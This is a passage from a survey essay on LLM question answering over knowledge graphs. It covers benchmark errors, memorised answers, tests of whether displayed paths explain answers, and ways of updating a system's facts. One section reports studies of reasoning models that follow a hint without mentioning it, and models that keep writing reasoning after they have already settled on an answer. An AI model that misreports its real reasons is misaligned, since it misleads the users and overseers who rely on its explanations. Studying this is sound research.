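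Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some deletions leave no other route to the answer. In those cases a fall in accuracy is unavoidable and reveals little about a system's reasoning. Their later benchmark, BRINK, addresses this by deleting only triples that other triples imply. A program finds rules that often hold in a graph, such as "if X's parent has a child Y, then Y is X's sibling". It then deletes a sibling triple, keeps the triples about the parent, and has GPT-4 write a question about the sibling. GPT-4o answered at least 90% of the questions on each of three graphs when given the remaining path and the rule, so most of them are answerable.

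The full systems still did worse without the direct triple. In one comparison with lenient scoring, F1 fell from 44.0 to 33.2 for Reasoning on Graphs and from 30.2 to 18.6 for Plan-on-Graph. About 70% of failures occurred because the search never found the remaining path. In the rest, the model had the evidence but misused it. For example, one system was asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton, and answered "Marriage".

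BRINK may be somewhat harsh, because its rules are not always valid. One rule is that a child's father and uncle are brothers, but the uncle could be the mother's brother, so a careful system might reasonably not draw that conclusion.

*MissDiag*, a more recent test, examines which missing triples lower scores the most. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 13 systems on 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, each with its own small set of supporting triples, and deleted up to 30% of each set. When they started with the triples nearest the answer, F1 fell by 10.3 to 21.3 points, depending on the system. Random deletion lowered it by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Deleting triples around the question's entity that didn't include the answer often made little difference, and it raised the score of NSM, an older trained system, by 24.1 points, presumably by removing distracting triples. The results suggest that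 the systems use the triples near the answer. Think-on-Graph still scored 68.1 after losing some of them, down from 79.5, but the entities' names stayed visible, so the model may have filled some gaps from memory.

### Answers the model already knew

Many benchmark questions don't require a graph. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 66.1 on WebQSP and 47.0 on CWQ when it wrote out its reasoning without a graph. Both benchmarks have been public for years, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training, as well as the underlying facts.

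A benchmark with accurate labels can still fail to test whether a model needs a knowledge graph. FreebaseQA had the most accurate labels in Zhang and colleagues' audit (98.7% correct), but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without a graph.

A correct answer earns the same point whether it came from the graph or from the model's weights, which makes systems harder to compare. Subtracting the score the model gets without the graph gives the net gain from the graph, but doesn't show which answers depended on it.

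*Generate-on-Graph* (2024) has the model supply missing triples, using neighbouring triples and what it learned in training. On versions of CWQ with triples deleted from the graph, it beat other prompting methods by an average of 5%. When the most triples were deleted, Think-on-Graph did worse than the same model with no graph. A triple supplied by a model can be correct without a source, so *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) checks separately whether a restored triple matches a deleted one and whether a passage of text supports it.

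BRINK replaces every name with a random number, so that Barack Obama might become 39, which removes most of the help a model gets from memory. Zhou and colleagues tested Generate-on-Graph this way on a small graph of family relationships. When they deleted the direct triples, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 60% to 58%. Many questions had several correct answers, however, and the system could still look up the others. Among the questions it got right, the share for which it named the answer whose triple was missing fell from 96% to 28%.

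Putting the names back considerably raised the scores of the systems Zhou and colleagues tested. Freebase's own codes, such as `/m/02mjmr` for Obama, helped hardly more than random numbers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised knowledge. Memorisation is probably part of the explanation, but names also carry clues. A model that has never encountered the name "Penelope Wilton" can still tell that it probably refers to a person, who could therefore be somebody's spouse.

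Invented names would keep such clues while preventing the model from answering from memory. A company's private graph offers similar conditions if its contents were not in the training data. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) approximates a private graph by selecting questions according to the model's existing knowledge. Researchers can also change the facts in a graph so that its answer can differ from the one in the model's memory. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Dell'Oro, 2026) does this with four increasingly altered versions of a graph.

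Questions about events after a model's training ended also prevent it from answering from memory. These questions soon expire, because the next model may learn the answers. KGQAGen-10k is easier to renew because it stores its queries, which a program can rerun to update the answer key when Wikidata changes.

### Whether the errors affect every system alike

The main defence of WebQSP and CWQ is that researchers need shared tests, and that mistakes in a shared test may leave the ranking intact. A little arithmetic shows when this works. Let c be the share of questions with a correct label, a the share of those that a system gets right, and b the share of faulty labels that it happens to match. Its score is then

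score = c × a + (1 − c) × b.

If two systems have the same b, their scores differ by c times the difference in a. If half the labels are faulty, the better system still comes first, but its lead is half as large.

The ranking can change if systems match different shares of the faulty labels. Suppose half the labels are faulty. A system that gets 90% of the sound questions right and matches 50% of the faulty labels scores 70%, while one that gets 80% of the sound questions right and matches 70% of the faulty labels scores 75%. Such differences are plausible, because a system trained on the benchmark's own training questions may learn the annotators' habits, and one that only prompts a general model has less opportunity to learn them.

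The audit didn't include rescoring the systems on corrected labels, so it doesn't settle whether this happens. The closest evidence is the change in ranking on KGQAGen-10k. Graph-constrained Reasoning led Think-on-Graph by 10 points in their published WebQSP results, but the two were level on KGQAGen-10k, where both used GPT-4o for the final answer. Better labels could explain this, but so could the new graph, the harder questions or the change of language model. Systems compared on the same test also need to be scored the same way, because the difference between exact and lenient matching can easily be larger than the gaps between leading systems.

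Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, because the researchers usually keep the questions and scoring the same. When Luo and colleagues removed the paths from Reasoning on Graphs, its F1 fell by more than 20 points, and differences in scoring could not explain the drop. Still, a benchmark with outdated answers can overstate the benefit of the graph. On the question about Peru's president, a model gets the point for finding Humala in Freebase but not for naming a later president from memory.

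## Whether the displayed path explains the answer

One of the worked examples in the Reasoning on Graphs paper is a question about the home stadium of the baseball team that won the 1946 World Series. The system searched Freebase and found two paths, shown here with shortened relation names:

```
1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Busch Stadium
1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Roger Dean Stadium
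```

The model answered "Busch Stadium", which matches the answer key, and gave the first path as its reason. But the second path has the same relations and goes through the same team, so it supports "Roger Dean Stadium" equally well. The displayed path therefore can't explain why the model chose Busch Stadium. The model may have learned in training that the Cardinals play their home games there and use Roger Dean Stadium, in Florida, for spring training, or it may have favoured whichever path came first in the prompt.

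Luo and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their system's reasoning is faithful and interpretable. The first is that the search finds more of the correct answers when the model proposes more relation paths, which measures search quality. The second is examples like this one, which show that people can read the explanations. Neither tests whether the model would have answered differently without the displayed path. Their experiment with random paths comes closer because it showed that the paths as a whole affect accuracy, but it doesn't link any particular answer to a particular path.

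### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Both stadium paths exist in the graph, so looking them up can't settle what the answer depended on. Researchers have to change the evidence and run the model again. Suppose a system answers "Madrid" to the World Cup question and displays the triples that name Spain as champion and Madrid as its capital. Four changes would be informative:

- Remove a displayed triple. If the system still answers "Madrid", it didn't need that triple.
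- Replace Spain with Argentina in the triple about the champion, and make sure Argentina's capital is also available. A system that follows the path should now answer "Buenos Aires".
- Remove triples that the system didn't display, such as Spain's number of titles. The answer should stay the same.
- Remove everything except the displayed triples. If the answer changes, the explanation left something out.

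Removing the displayed path to see whether the answer changes can mislead in both directions. If the model could have answered from either the path or its memory, removing the path won't change the answer, even if the model did use the path. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the path wasn't necessary. Replacing a fact in the path is more informative because the path then contradicts the model's memory. Even when the model didn't use the path, the answer can change because the deletion garbled the prompt or because the model's output varies between runs. A good experiment therefore also removes the same amount of unrelated material and reruns the unchanged prompt for comparison.

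### Giving the model another question's triples

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), Arquimedes Canedo of Siemens describes 16 experiments, totaling 30,841 trials, on how models use triples in a prompt. The experiments used 125 questions about Wikidata and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. For each question, a program used the correct SPARQL query to assemble a set of triples, normally 50. The set contained the triples that the query passes through, which Canedo calls the answer path, and genuine facts about nearby entities.

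One experiment replaced each question's triples with those of another question, so that a model asked where a poet is buried might receive facts about a university. Canedo ran it with two prompts. The strict prompt told the model to use only the supplied facts and to list the triples it used. The permissive prompt let it add its own knowledge. The scores are F1, computed here on the words of the answers:

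| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |

Under the strict prompt, almost none of the correct answers remained correct after the swap. The models evidently needed relevant triples before they would answer, but this doesn't prove that they took the answers from those triples, because the strict prompt suppresses answers from memory. With no triples, the models scored 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 when told to answer as best they could. A model that remembered the answer but gave it only after finding a matching triple would produce the same results as one that learned the answer from the triple.

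Under the permissive prompt, the average of 0.231 combines very different scores for two groups of questions. With the wrong triples, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they could not. The models therefore almost always needed the correct triples for unfamiliar questions, but they often answered familiar ones correctly without a single relevant triple. If a system had displayed the correct path next to one of those familiar answers, the path would have been true, but the model would not have needed it to reach the answer.

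Canedo also did the reverse with four of the models, keeping the answer path and replacing all the other triples with unrelated ones. F1 hardly changed, going from 0.579 to 0.583. Together, the two experiments roughly match what supporters of graphs would predict, that only the triples on the path matter. However, this path comes from the benchmark's query. The models also listed the triples they had supposedly used, but no experiment removed those to see whether the answer changed.

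The paper reports "evidence faithfulness", the share of listed triples that match a triple in the prompt. This measures whether a citation is grounded, so "citation accuracy" would be a better name. The share fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as unrelated triples filled the prompt, while the answers stayed equally good. By the paper's definition, the fall should mean that the models altered or invented slightly more citations. Canedo attributes it to models citing irrelevant triples more often, but an irrelevant triple still counts as a match if it is in the prompt.

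Other results also suggest that answer quality and citation accuracy don't always improve together. Canedo wrote the triples in seven formats, and Turtle, the format with the highest F1, had the lowest citation accuracy, 0.796. Asking for the evidence before the answer raised citation accuracy by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021.

### A retracted finding and the limits of the design

Canedo's initial analysis suggested that supplying a correct set of triples lowered F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and 0.338 on four-hop questions. Canedo retracts this finding in the paper because only the prompt with triples told the models to use just the supplied facts, so the comparison mixed the effect of the triples with that of the instruction. When both prompts included the instruction, the triples raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. The gain at four hops was 0.147, but with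 only 12 questions it was statistically inconclusive.

Triples may still sometimes do harm, despite the retraction. When the models could also use their memory, they scored 0.425 on the four-hop questions with triples and 0.545 without a graph, although the two prompts again differed in wording. Anyone who tests faithfulness by deleting a path can easily repeat the original mistake by also deleting the instruction to use that path.

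For a similar reason, the two columns of the table can't be compared. The strict prompt requires a fixed answer format, while the permissive one allows free text, which the scoring program parses less reliably. Depending on how the program handled free text, the strict prompt appeared either to lower F1 by 0.045 or to raise it by 0.039, and both results were statistically significant. Canedo concludes that the study can't measure this effect.

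The study also involved no searching, because a program built each set of triples from the correct query. Even so, the triples contained every answer for only 92 of the 117 questions whose answers could appear among them. For the question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the program collected facts about Alexander von Humboldt and Alex Salmond instead. All the one-hop and two-hop questions come from one benchmark and all those with more hops from another, so differences between the two groups may come from the benchmarks rather than the number of hops.

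The experiment's most important limit for the purpose of explanation is that it replaced the evidence with irrelevant triples, which usually didn't contradict the right answer. It therefore doesn't show whether a model would follow a triple that disagrees with its memory.

### Removing what an answer cites

Terrenzi and colleagues tested the displayed evidence more directly. Their agent explores a graph built from 275 paragraphs, then answers a question and cites the entities that support its answer. The researchers removed those entities and ran a new agent on the same question. To limit the influence of memory, they used only 25 questions that the underlying model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, had got wrong without retrieval.

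They also tried two stricter versions of the agent. The "visited-only" version couldn't cite an entity that it hadn't visited, and the "evidence-first" version had to submit valid citations before giving its answer. The table lists how many of the 25 questions each version answered correctly:

| Change to the graph | Ordinary agent | Visited-only | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 18 | 20 |
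| Cited entities removed | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| As many random entities removed | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Everything except cited entities removed | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Text of uncited entities hidden | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Removing the cited entities cut the number of correct answers roughly in half, while removing random ones left that number almost unchanged. The cited entities therefore usually included something the agent needed. Removing them changed around 70% of the answers, compared with about a third for random removal, which may be close to the normal variation between runs.

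The citations were less successful as complete explanations. When the ordinary agent had only its cited entities, it still answered 17 questions correctly, but the two stricter versions answered only 6 and 7. Making an agent cite properly evidently didn't make it cite everything it needed. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because an agent moves through the graph from one entity to the next, and the experiment had removed most of the entities it could pass through. When the researchers left the uncited entities in place and hid only their text, the stricter versions answered 16 and 15 questions correctly.

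With 25 questions, each answer is worth four percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The large differences suggest that the cited entities do affect the answers, but the ordinary agent still got 9 questions right without the entities it had cited. It may have found another route through the graph, or drawn on training data that it had failed to use in the original test.

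### Scoring the parts of a path

The same idea can explain a single answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical system that does this automatically. A language model extracts triples from medical articles to build a graph. For each multiple-choice question, a program finds the shortest path between the entities in the question and turns the path into text for the model. It then removes one node, relation or whole triple at a time and records whether the model chooses a different option. The part whose removal changes the answer most often becomes the explanation.

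In the paper's example, a baby's missing kidneys led to oligohydramnios (too little amniotic fluid), which caused pulmonary hypoplasia (underdeveloped lungs). The question is whether doctors classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The path connected the two conditions through persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn, and the model answered "an association". When the program removed the hypertension node, the model switched to "a sequence". The system then presented the hypertension to the user as "the most important condition for answering the question".

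The paper doesn't mention that "a sequence" is the right answer. Doctors call this chain of events the Potter sequence. The node that the system identified as most important apparently led the model to the wrong answer. That is useful to a developer looking for the cause of a mistake, but a doctor could easily take the same message as a reason to trust the answer, when it shows only that the node influenced the answer, not that the node is a good reason for it.

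The example also shows that results from single deletions are fragile. Removing only the relation between hypertension and oligohydramnios changed the answer to "a sequence", but removing the whole triple, which included that relation, left the answer at "an association". Deleting a node or relation leaves an incomplete statement, such as "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for", and the model may have reacted to the odd wording.

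Removing whole triples was the most disruptive kind of removal in 57 of 128 cases from one set of medical questions and 23 of 37 from another. These counts rank the kinds of removal but don't measure how often a removal changed the answer. The method needed about 20 model calls per question, compared with more than 60 for a similar method that deletes a few words at a time from the retrieved text.

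Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, object that Balanos and colleagues never evaluated the quality of their explanations. Their own system also removes nodes and relations, and it replaces some names with synonyms. Instead of recording only whether the answer changes, it measures how much. If a₀ is the original answer and aₚ is the answer after a change to part p, the importance of p is

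Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, aₚ),

where sim is the similarity in meaning between the two answers. The system then divides every score by the highest one for that question, so the most important part always gets a 1.

This last step discards the information that matters most for faithfulness, which is how large the original scores were. Suppose a model answers from memory, and removing each of a path's three parts changes the wording slightly or not at all, giving importance scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. After the division, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, which could also come from a model that relied heavily on the first part. A user would need to see the original scores to tell the two models apart.

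Li and colleagues evaluated their explanations by assuming that the important parts of the graph were those most similar in meaning to the model's answer. For example, if the answer is that two characters in a story set off to wash clothes, the node "Clothes" counts as important. By this standard, their explanations scored 14.81% higher on F1 than those of the method that deletes words. But a part can resemble the answer without influencing it. In the World Series example, the node "Busch Stadium" would count as important regardless of how the model made its choice.

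### Two other uses of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened had something been different. In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) apply this idea to a model with 8 billion weights that they had trained further on a graph of bioinformatics software. Their method gives each node and relation in a small graph a number between 0 and 1, then adjusts these numbers to find a small deletion that changes the graph's meaning as much as possible. They then show the model the original and reduced graphs and compare the pipelines of software tools it proposes.

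In one case they report, the model proposed Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare when it had the full graph. When the last three were removed from the graph, its new list overlapped with the first by only about 10%. Yet the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, had been very low for the deleted tools (below 0.002). This is a reason to be cautious about using those weights to explain an answer.

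The case shows that the model's output depended on the graph in its prompt, but it is weaker evidence of which parts the output depended on. The method chose its deletions by comparing word counts in text versions of the two graphs, without using the model, so it would have chosen the same deletions for any model. The paper calls the method "precise and faithful", which seems too strong given that the case covers only one pipeline and the explanation doesn't depend on the model it is supposed to explain.

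Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, use counterfactual prompts to improve a system's confidence scores. After the model has answered from the retrieved paths, they tell it to assume that its answer was wrong because the paths were poor, and ask again. A further prompt blames the way the model used the paths. A last prompt compares the three answers and gives each distinct answer a probability under each of the three conditions. The system chooses the answer with the highest value of

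CCI = (average probability) × (1 − variation),

where the variation is the difference between an answer's highest and lowest probability across the conditions.

In practice this is a vote. The last prompt instructs the model to use the same probabilities for all three conditions, equal to the share of the three answers that agree. If the model follows this instruction, the variation is always zero, and an answer scores about 0.67 if it appears twice and 1 if it appears three times.

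The scores were nevertheless much more realistic than the model's original confidence. On one-hop WebQSP questions with GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.196. Without the counterfactual prompts the gap was 0.245, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. Users can judge from the scores how far to trust an answer, but the scores provide no evidence about whether the answer depended on the path, because the retrieved paths stay the same throughout.

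### Whether models state their real reasons

Many systems display an explanation that the model writes, often including a path. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) used Freebase to check such reasoning. They first tested whether models can recognise a valid path. Some of the paths had a wrong entity, the right triples in the wrong order, or triples from another question. Without examples to learn from, ChatGPT judged about 90% of the paths for CWQ correctly, though the models were weaker at noticing a wrong order.

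The researchers then had models write out their reasoning on 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from another benchmark, GrailQA, all needing at least two hops. A program matched each step to the most similar triple in Freebase and checked whether the triples formed a connected path from the question to a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning that passes this check faithful, but in the terms used here it is grounded and correct.

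The models gave correct answers considerably more often than correct reasoning, and the gap was wider for larger models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be able to recall the final answer without having to reason their way to it. Consistent with this, when Luo and colleagues let a model write paths freely on CWQ, only 48.1% of its correct answers came with a grounded path.

The matching is lenient in one respect. A step's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: its similarity to the triple, and how well it matches each of the triple's two names. A step passes if the average is at least 0.7. When both names match perfectly, the similarity only has to reach 0.1, because (0.1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.7. The matching would therefore probably accept "Madrid is the largest city in Spain" as a match for (Spain, capital, Madrid). It is also too strict in another respect,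 because a true step can fail if Freebase lacks the fact. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, offer a better chance of seeing what influenced a result. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a user's opinion. If the hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The test therefore includes a known influence on the answer, which most studies of graph paths lack.

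The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues had found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. How a model was trained predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

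Using a simple keyword search, Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) investigates this gap. It also describes research on models' internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. A system that shows its users only a final explanation is probably leaving out influences that the model mentioned in its thinking.

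None of these tests used a knowledge graph, and they measure a different kind of failure. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it leaves out a real influence, whereas a system that displays a path the model didn't need includes something that had no influence on the answer, or at least wasn't necessary for it. Both may have happened in the World Series example, where the model displayed a path that couldn't settle the answer and left out whatever did. So even if models usually acknowledged the hints they used, that would not show that a displayed path is faithful.

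### Justifications that a reader can check

Supporters of graphs can reply that a justification doesn't need to describe the process that produced the answer. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author came to believe the theorem. Likewise, if true triples establish that Spain is the champion and that Madrid is its capital, a reader can accept "Madrid" even if the model produced it from memory.

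*OntoKG-EQ* mentions a result that fits this view. When Ahmad and Khan removed graph retrieval from a system, its answers overlapped with the reference answers about as much as before but no longer came with traceable evidence. The graph's main contribution would then be the evidence. However, overlap in wording is a crude measure of quality and may have missed mistakes that the graph had prevented.

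The reply succeeds only if the triples are true and establish the answer. Checking whether they are true is easier than checking whether they establish the answer. In Canedo's experiments with different formats, about 85% of the cited triples matched one in the prompt, and a program could flag the rest. A triple that matches the graph may still be false because the graph is wrong, and provenance helps check for this.

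Displayed paths more often fail to establish the answer. The path to Busch Stadium neither explains nor justifies that answer, because the same relations also lead to Roger Dean Stadium. A reader who sees only the displayed path cannot tell. A system could easily fix that by listing every entity the same relations reach, which would at least show that the model had selected one of several candidates. The path to Niall Ferguson's wife through their child fails in a similar way.

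When Terrenzi and colleagues kept only the cited entities, they also roughly tested the justifications, since a new agent received little besides the cited evidence. Of the questions each version had answered correctly with the full graph, the ordinary agent again got 14 of 19 right, the visited-only version 5 of 18 and the evidence-first version 7 of 20. When the other entities stayed in the graph with their text hidden, the numbers rose to 18, 15 and 15. The citations were thus much more useful to an agent that could also see how they fitted into the graph. The same may be true of human readers, but only experiments with people can show whether they catch mistakes this way.

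A system can avoid the conflict between justification and explanation if a program computes the answer from the evidence, as a database does when it runs a query. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin et al., 2026) does this for questions about whether one thing makes another more or less likely. Each relation in a path counts as +1 if it increases the next item and −1 if it decreases it, and the program multiplies these signs. If heavy rain raises a river and a high river reduces ferry traffic, the product is (+1) × (−1) = −1, so heavy rain reduces ferry traffic. The program then weighs all the paths against each other.

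When the evidence on one side is strong enough, the program's result is the final answer, and the paths explain it. When the evidence is weak or conflicting, a language model can decide instead, and the paths may not explain its answer. The language model also generates the graph in this system, so a path can faithfully explain the answer and still contain false statements.

The reply therefore works for a reader who wants to verify one answer and has a path that rules out the alternatives. But a hospital that edits its graph because a drug is no longer safe can't tell from a sound justification for the old recommendation whether the model will stop recommending the drug.

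## Whether changing the graph updates the system

On 1 March 2026, Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal, a job that Alex Chriss had taken in 2023. Suppose the users of a question-answering system ask who leads PayPal and where that person studied. The right answers used to be Chriss and Tufts University. They are now Lores and the Polytechnic University of Valencia. Neither man's education changed, so a small graph needs only one edit:

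- (PayPal, chief executive, Alex Chriss) becomes (PayPal, chief executive, Enrique Lores)
- (Alex Chriss, educated at, Tufts University) stays
- (Enrique Lores, educated at, Polytechnic University of Valencia) stays

A query that follows "chief executive, then educated at" now returns Valencia. But most systems put a language model between the graph and the user, and that model may have learned about Chriss in training. How much the graph helps also depends on how well the company could have updated the system by retraining the model, editing its weights or adding news articles to a text index instead.

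### Retraining can leave both names in the weights

*LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that developers rarely release major updates of their models. Even a new model's training text includes years of articles that correctly named Chriss when they were published, so the model may learn both names and answer with the older one.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for this problem in four small open models. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, including 208 changes of chief executive, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new names. They asked each question once without a date and once with a date from the new holder's term. Among the changes that a model seemed to know about, it preferred the old name without the date but the new one with it in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the model. A one-line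 prefix giving the date brought out the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases. Some of that success is to be expected, because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases in which a date helped.

More recent models do this too, sometimes far more often. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all 696 districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew about the reform. But when asked undated questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

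The placement of the date mattered. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never named only the old province. Adding a date to users' questions is therefore an easy improvement, though it can't help a model that never learned about the change.

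Further training on recent text doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. *Carpe Diem* (2023), a study of models trained on successive versions of Wikipedia, found that they did badly on facts that had changed, with exact-match scores near zero for numbers and dates.

### Editing the weights

ROME, a model-editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one weight matrix W as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads "PayPal", this part of the network receives a vector k, the key, and produces the vector Wk, from which later layers work out facts about PayPal. ROME finds a vector v that would make the model answer "Enrique Lores", then changes the matrix so that the key produces v:

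W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the outputs for other keys close to what they were. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads the change over several layers so that it can make many edits at once.

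An edited model may well answer "Lores" when asked who runs PayPal. The question about education is harder because the model has to derive the new name internally, possibly without writing it, and then use it to retrieve a university. The edit added nothing about Valencia to the weights, so they must already encode where Lores studied. The edited part of the network also has to pass on his identity in a form, and at a layer, that the second step can use.

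Cohen and colleagues call such consequences "ripple effects". Their benchmark RippleEdits (2024) tests whether facts that follow from an edit change with it. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests this with questions of two to four hops, some based on invented changes and others on 1,868 real ones, and reports that the editing methods of the time "fail catastrophically". *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On the real changes, GPT-J answered 4.8% of the questions correctly when MEMIT made each question's edit separately, and none when it made all the edits together. With MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 4.6%.

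Researchers still use GPT-J, an old model, to find out why edits fail. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separately scores whether the edited fact survives rewording, whether the other fact in the question is still intact, and whether the model can combine the two. It also tries editing different layers and writing the same edit more than once. Repeating an edit makes sense if a model has several routes to a fact, as Hochman and colleagues found.

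GLAME (2024) uses a knowledge graph to find the related facts that an edit should affect. *xpSHACL* (Publio and Labra Gayo, 2025) describes its aim as keeping the edit consistent with the relationships in the graph. For the PayPal edit, a program would look up Lores in a graph such as Wikidata and collect the triples around him, including the one about Valencia. A graph neural network, which combines each entity's vector with those of its neighbours, turns this subgraph into a vector that GLAME uses to calculate v. GLAME then makes the same kind of rank-one change as ROME. The edit to PayPal's chief executive thus carries some information about where Lores studied.

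This can only help with facts the program collects. It also leaves two copies of the knowledge, one in the graph and one in the weights, and someone would have to edit both if Lores left. *K-Edit* (2025) also uses graph data to guide edits and reports better multi-hop reasoning, with thousands of edits at a time.

### Old pages in a text index

The company updates a text index by adding articles about Lores. It usually keeps the articles about Chriss because people may still ask about the past, so a search can return either.

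Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, including PayPal's change of chief executive from Alex Chriss to Lores. With the date set to 8 August 2026, five months after Lores had started, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model searched PayPal's website, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then answered that he was, citing an outdated article on the site.

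Such mistakes were fairly uncommon. Luna answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly when it used its own web search. Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six other model configurations the same saved search results. When a model opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the results, 6.4% of its answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. For athletes who had changed clubs, the figures for the open models were 20.2% and 2.1%. The study left each model to open a page or not, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. The extracts still contained the previous officer's name for 8 of 13 changes of senior officers at large American companies.

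A graph avoids much of this problem because an editor can add Lores and remove Chriss in the same place, without having to find and correct every article that mentions Chriss.

### The stadium in Think-on-Graph

Sun and colleagues claim that Think-on-Graph makes knowledge correctable, because a user who sees a wrong answer can trace the displayed path back to the faulty triple. Their evidence is a single illustrated case. The question is which stadium hosts spring training for the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system identified the Philadelphia Phillies, followed a triple from the team to its stadium and answered "Bright House Field". After reviewing the path, the system attributed the error to an outdated triple and gave another name, Spectrum Field. The user could then have the triple corrected and ask again.

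The path helped locate the error, but the system relied on the language model for the correction, and the model's knowledge also goes out of date. Sun and colleagues describe Spectrum Field as the old name, although it replaced Bright House Field in 2017. The stadium has been called BayCare Ballpark since 2021, so changing the triple to "Spectrum Field" in 2023, when the paper appeared, would have replaced one outdated name with another.

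One case also can't show how often an edit to the graph changes the answer, particularly in a system that answers from the model's memory when its search fails. The usual benchmarks don't help because they use Freebase, which stopped changing in 2015. A proper test would change many triples, ask questions that depend on them, and check that unrelated answers stay the same.

### Changing thousands of triples

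Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test with their own system, GMeLLo, which combines a language model with Wikidata. For the PayPal example, it would work like this:

1. The model reads a sentence saying that Lores now leads PayPal and turns it into a triple, choosing the relation from a list of 50.
2. A program removes PayPal's existing link to a chief executive and adds the new one.
3. When a user asks where PayPal's chief executive studied, the model writes the chain "PayPal, chief executive, educated at".
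4. The program converts the chain into a SPARQL query and runs it on the updated graph.
5. Separately, the model answers the question after reading the edited sentences that seem most relevant. If its answer differs from the graph's, the graph's answer wins. If the query finds nothing, the system uses the model's answer.

They compared GMeLLo with MeLLo, the method that *MQuAKE* proposes, which keeps the edits as sentences. MeLLo splits a question into simpler ones, has the model answer each, and then checks whether the answer contradicts an edit in the store. These are the percentages of questions that each system answered correctly with GPT-J:

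| Edits in the store | MeLLo (sentences) | GMeLLo (graph) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented changes, one question's edits at a time | 20.3 | 76.3 |
| Invented changes, all 3,000 questions' edits together | 9.8 | 49.0 |
| Real changes, one question's edit at a time | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Real changes, all 1,868 questions' edits together | 30.7 | 81.5 |

When the store held only one real change, storing it as a sentence worked almost as well as storing it in a graph. With all the real changes stored together, MeLLo often retrieved the wrong sentence, while GMeLLo lost only about five points. This is good evidence that a system can follow many edits to a graph. However, in GMeLLo the database's answer overrides the model's, so the result may not apply to systems that put triples in a prompt and let the model write the answer.

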